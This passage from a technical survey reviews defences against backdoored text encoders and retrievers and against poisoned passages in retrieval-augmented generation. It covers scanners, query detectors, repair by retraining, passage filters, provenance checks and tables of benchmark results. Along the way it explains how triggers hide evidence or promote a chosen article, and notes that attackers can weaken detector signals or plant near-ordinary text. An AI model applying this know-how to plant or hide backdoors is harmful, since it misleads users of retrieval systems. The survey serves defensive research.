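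### Scanners for text encoders

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Assimilation Matters*, adapted the search to text. Their scanner, AMDET, optimises a vector $v$ and inserts it into the input as if it were the vector of a word, so it doesn't have to find an actual word. They had noticed that in a backdoored text encoder, a trigger draws most of the attention from the other words, and the output vectors at all positions in the text become similar. AMDET looks for a $v$ that has this effect. In simplified form, it minimises

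$$L(v) = -\,\overline{\cos(h_i,h_j)} + \lambda\cos\big(E(x),E(x\oplus v)\big) + \gamma\cos\big(E(x\oplus v),E_0(x\oplus v)\big)$$

Here $h_i$ is the output at position $i$, the bar is an average over all pairs of positions, and $E_0$ is a trusted model of the same family. The second term rewards a $v$ that changes the text's vector, and the third rewards one that affects the suspect and trusted models differently. $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ are the weights on these terms.

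The trusted model is essential. When Wang and colleagues removed the third term, AMDET found none of the backdoors in that test.

AMDET scanned 1,800 backdoored and 1,800 clean text encoders of the kind that match captions to images, including OpenAI's CLIP. It found 89% of the backdoored ones and took about five and a half minutes per model. But OpenAI's official CLIP model also contained directions that behaved like a backdoor, although nobody had planted them. To screen these out, AMDET examines the shape of the loss around $v$, which is usually a smoother bowl when an attacker has trained the backdoor.

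If each test used equal numbers of clean and backdoored models, AMDET's published precision implies that it wrongly flagged about 13% of the clean models based on CLIP and on LongCLIP, a variant for longer texts. At these rates, if 10 of 1,000 models on a hub had backdoors, AMDET would flag about nine of them along with nearly 130 clean models. A flag alone would therefore be weak evidence of a backdoor, but it could help a developer decide which models to examine further. The results cover only fixed triggers with a single target, and Wang and colleagues didn't test passage retrievers.

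*LMSanitator* (Wei, Meng and colleagues, 2023) scans general-purpose language models for the kind of backdoor that Shen and colleagues planted, in which a trigger makes the model output a vector the attacker chose in advance. It searches for this abnormal output vector because searching for the trigger itself often failed. It correctly classified 92.8% of 960 models, half of them backdoored. It also found 11 of the 12 backdoors in two models that other researchers had published on Hugging Face.

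While the model is in use, the system can also check whether an input produces a vector close to one that the scan recovered and, if so, remove the trigger from the text before continuing. This cut attack success to below 1% in most tests without changing any weights. This defense depends on the user leaving the language model frozen, since retraining could move the vectors.

An operator could do something similar with a retriever, which normally stays frozen once the index is built. The passages closest to a recovered vector would also show what the backdoor promotes. But Wei and colleagues tested classification and labelling names in text, so this use is speculative.

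### Three ways to spot a triggered query

Trigger inversion starts from the model and works back to an input that sets off the backdoor. Xu and colleagues adapted it to retrievers by placing an artificial word vector $u$ before sample questions and adjusting it to maximise the average of

$$D(q,u) - 0.5\,D_0(q,u),\qquad D(q,u) = 1-\cos\big(E(q),E(u\oplus q)\big)$$

$D$ measures how far $u$ moves the query's vector in the suspect retriever, and $D_0$ measures the same in a clean one. Subtracting $D_0$ penalises words that would move the vector in any retriever. Each query then gets a score for how closely one of its words resembles $u$. This score suits a single-word trigger such as "author", but a trigger that is a topic or a grammatical error may not correspond to any single word vector.

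Spectral signatures need only the vectors of a batch of queries. The method finds the direction $w$ along which the vectors vary most and scores each query by $\big((E(q)-\bar e)\cdot w\big)^2$, where $\bar e$ is the average vector. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the queries contains a trigger that shifts their vectors by $d$, the shift adds $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\lVert d\rVert^2$ to the variance along $d$. When $\varepsilon$ is 3%, this is only $0.029\lVert d\rVert^2$, and the ordinary variation between subjects can be larger. The method should therefore work best when the trigger is common in the batch or shifts the vectors by a large amount.

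Activation clustering divides the query vectors into two groups and treats the smaller one as suspicious. It gives a query a higher suspicion score the closer the query is to the centre of that group relative to the centre of the other. In a classifier, a defender can cluster each label separately, which makes a second group within a label stand out. A retriever's queries have no labels, so the two groups may just reflect two topics.

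### How seven detectors performed

Xu and colleagues tested seven detectors on 1,000 unmodified questions from MuSiQue, without indicating which 30 contained the trigger "author". They fitted each method that required it on 128 randomly chosen questions and scored the other 872, repeating this 200 times.

They measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen triggered query scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. A value of 50% is chance. They then report the average distance from chance over $n$ runs:

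$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lvert \mathrm{AUROC}_i - 50\rvert$$

A $\Delta$ of 50 means perfect separation and 0 means none. The table gives the results for the backdoor that hides evidence and the one that always promotes the article about Pavia Cathedral.

| Detector | What it uses | Δ, hidden evidence | Δ, fixed article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | Query vectors | 46.5 | 40.4 |
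| Top-k instability | Search results | 44.6 | 34.0 |
| Activation clustering | Query vectors | 41.2 | 35.3 |
| PICCOLO (trigger inversion) | Weights and a clean retriever | 40.0 | 26.7 |
| Neural Cleanse (trigger inversion) | Weights and a clean retriever | 38.2 | 25.0 |
| STRIP | Search results | 20.6 | 22.3 |
| RAP | Query vectors | 11.4 | 6.3 |

Top-k instability inserts harmless words into a query and checks how many of the top three documents change. RAP also inserts harmless words but measures how far the query's vector moves. STRIP joins half of the query to halves of other queries and measures how varied the retrieved documents are. The two trigger-inversion entries are separate runs of the same adapted procedure, so the table compares six distinct methods.

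Five of the seven entries separated triggered from clean queries fairly well, but $\Delta$ overstates their usefulness because it ignores the sign, so a run counts as a success even if triggered queries scored lower than clean ones. For activation clustering on the fixed-article backdoor, the average AUROC was 68.1%, but it would have been 85.3% if triggered queries had scored higher in every run. A defender who doesn't know which queries contain the trigger can't tell whether they scored higher or lower in a particular run.

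Top-k instability was usually lower for triggered queries than for clean ones on this backdoor, giving an AUROC of 16%. This was presumably because the cathedral article stayed on the list whatever words the researchers inserted. A defender who looked for unstable results would have flagged the wrong queries.

False alarms are another problem when triggers are rare. If a detector flagged 24 of the 30 triggered queries and 5% of the clean ones, it would raise about 48 false alarms, twice the number of correct alarms.

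It is also uncertain how much of the separation comes from the backdoor. Questions that contain "author" tend to be about books, so even a clean retriever might place their vectors together. Xu and colleagues don't report the detectors' results on a clean retriever, which would show how much separation exists without the backdoor. They also measured how well the detectors separate queries, but not whether the detectors can tell a backdoored retriever from a clean one.

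An attacker can also weaken the signals these detectors use without disabling the backdoor, so a negative result doesn't prove that a retriever is safe.

### Attempts to remove a backdoor

The simplest repair is to fine-tune the retriever on clean pairs in the hope of removing the backdoor. Xu and colleagues did this with 27,500 pairs for between 5 and 30 passes through the data. In a second version, they first pruned the model by setting the smallest 30% of the weights in its linear layers to zero, and kept them at zero during fine-tuning. The table gives answer F1 for the evidence-hiding backdoor in E5.

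| Repair | HotpotQA, clean | HotpotQA, triggered | TriviaQA, clean | TriviaQA, triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.99 | 25.62 | 72.35 | 46.71 |
| Fine-tuning | 55.51 | 25.46 | 70.62 | 47.50 |
| Pruning and fine-tuning | 54.16 | 25.52 | 71.74 | 47.64 |

After repair, gaps of 23 to 30 points remained between clean and triggered questions, and on HotpotQA they were slightly larger than before. These are each method's best results, because the researchers picked the checkpoint with the highest triggered F1. A third repair, which they adapted from image classification, also failed to raise triggered F1.

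A likely reason is that contrastive training changes a retriever little once it scores the right passage far above the others, and a backdoored retriever already handles clean queries well. The effect would be stronger if the repair reused data from the attack. This may have happened, because Xu and colleagues also used 27,500 clean pairs from the same source when they planted the backdoor. A defender with different data might do somewhat better.

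Fine-tuning has worked better on classifiers. Wei and colleagues found that backdoors in fine-tuned language models faded as the training set grew. They also cite Shen and colleagues, who found that triggers became much less effective once the training set exceeded 32,000 examples. The repair set for E5 had slightly fewer examples than that, so the comparison doesn't show whether retriever backdoors are harder to remove or the defender needed more varied data.

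A defender who has recovered the trigger can repair the retriever more directly by adding the trigger to clean queries and training the retriever to match them with their correct passages. This reverses the false pairs that created the backdoor. Each training step has a strong effect because the correct passages start with low scores for those queries. But the accuracy of the recovered trigger limits how well the repair works, and the repair would not remove a second backdoor that uses a different trigger.

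The most successful repair in these studies, from *LMSanitator*, removes the trigger from the input and leaves the backdoor in the model. This would be hard to do for a retriever when the trigger is a word the user needs, because deleting "Xbox" from a question about the Xbox also deletes its subject.

### Filtering passages and rewriting queries

A planted passage can sometimes be found without examining the retriever. One common filter uses a language model to compute the average log-likelihood of a passage's words,

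$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

where $w_1$ to $w_n$ are the words. Gibberish scores very low because the model can't predict it. Another filter looks for passages whose vectors are unusually long, since a long vector can raise the dot product with many queries.

Long and colleagues tried both filters on their ungrammatical passages. With GPT-2 as the language model, the log-likelihoods of 100 planted passages overlapped with those of 210,000 ordinary Wikipedia passages, while ten passages from the gradient-based attack by Zhong and colleagues stood out clearly. Vector length didn't separate the ungrammatical passages from ordinary ones either. Both filters detect side effects of optimising a passage against a clean retriever. An attacker who has backdoored the retriever doesn't need to do this and can plant almost ordinary text.

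Paraphrasing queries worked far better against this attack, as described earlier. But Long and colleagues warn that paraphrasing may change a query's meaning, and a paraphrase that loses a detail can make the retriever return the wrong passage even when there is no attack.

Zhang and colleagues benchmarked seven defences against crafted passages on an unaltered Contriever. The table covers the three attacks that use triggers. An attack succeeded if the language model refused to answer a triggered question from Natural Questions.

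| Defence | AgentPoison | BadRAG | Phantom |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 35% | 0% |
| Log-likelihood filter | 100% | 35% | 4% |
| Vector-length filter | 100% | 36% | 3% |
| Paraphrasing | 48% | 34% | 30% |
| RobustRAG | 49% | 30% | 14% |
| InstructRAG | 4% | 15% | 0% |
| AstuteRAG | 8% | 1% | 0% |
| TrustRAG | 2% | 1% | 0% |

Neither filter helped. The vector-length filter may have failed partly because the benchmark compared vectors by cosine similarity, which gives an attacker no reason to make them long. The filter might do better with the dot product, but an operator worried about long vectors could switch to cosine similarity instead.

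Paraphrasing halved AgentPoison's success, probably by altering its optimised trigger, but had almost no effect on BadRAG. Phantom's measured success rose, which is odd because the attack hadn't worked at all without a defence. The measure counts refusals whether or not the attacker caused them, so some may have come from worse retrieval after the paraphrase.

The last four defences change how the language model uses the retrieved text. InstructRAG, for example, prompts it to reason explicitly about which passages are useful, and AstuteRAG has it compare them with its own knowledge. TrustRAG combines changes of this kind with a filter. It did best overall, but in the Phantom test it reduced the share of questions the system answered correctly from 99% without any defence to 82%.

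Refusals are also easier to prevent than false answers. The attack by Zou and colleagues plants passages that support a false answer. AstuteRAG lowered its success rate only from 62% to 58%, and InstructRAG only to 57%, while TrustRAG lowered it to 5%. An attacker who combined a trigger with plausible false claims would therefore probably get past AstuteRAG and InstructRAG more often than the table indicates.

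When Zhang and colleagues added more texts containing the right answers to the corpus, without any special defence, AgentPoison's success rate fell from 99% to 5% and BadRAG's from 35% to 1%. The genuine passages took most of the top five places. An operator can get some of this benefit by indexing several independent sources on the same subject, though this is difficult for topics that few sources cover.

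A reranker's internal activity can also help detect poisoning. *Defending RAG Against Knowledge Poisoning Using Cross-Encoder Activation Signals* (Moradi, Noughabi and colleagues, 2026) examines this activity as the reranker processes the query with each passage. The paper's system, CEG-RAG, first checks whether the retrieved set contains poison, then identifies and replaces suspicious passages. It detected more than 85% of poisoned sets and located more than 88.4% of the poisoned passages, with very few false alarms. It cut attack success by an average of 88.74% across three datasets.

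This approach has an advantage against triggers because it examines a passage with the query that retrieved it, while the attack is active. But Moradi and colleagues report results for only one poisoning attack, so it is uncertain whether the same signals would reveal a passage crafted for a trigger. A detector of crafted text may also miss a backdoor that promotes a genuine article, such as the one about Pavia Cathedral.

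### Knowing where a retriever came from

Trigger inversion and AMDET both need a clean model for comparison. A developer who has one can often avoid the problem by using it instead of the suspect model. Zhang and colleagues leave backdoored retrievers out of their benchmark, partly because they consider the attack unrealistic for systems with closed or publicly trusted retrievers. That judgment is reasonable only if the developer can verify that the model is the trusted one.

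A digital signature lets users check that a retriever's model file is the one its publisher released. The publisher computes a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check both the fingerprint and the signature. If an attacker changes even one weight, the fingerprint no longer matches. This protects against altered copies and compromised downloads, but not against a publisher who unknowingly trained on poisoned data, since the signature on the backdoored model would be valid.

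Records of the training data fill part of that gap. If the publisher lists the datasets and their fingerprints, others can inspect the data for false pairs, such as many unrelated questions that all lead to one document. If someone later finds poison in a dataset, the records also show which models used that dataset. But inspection would probably miss a clean-label attack such as the one by Long and colleagues. The records also help only if they are true, and a dishonest publisher can leave out the poisoned pairs.

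A developer who distrusts a specialised retriever can repeat the specialised training from a trusted general-purpose model. This takes much less compute than training a language model from scratch. Long and colleagues fine-tuned Contriever in only 1,000 steps, and Xu and colleagues adapted a version of it to agentic search in a single pass through the training data. The developer must then recompute the vectors for the whole corpus, unless the new training changes only the query encoder. The developer should also vet the training pairs as carefully as the base model, because retraining on the same poisoned pairs would restore the backdoor.
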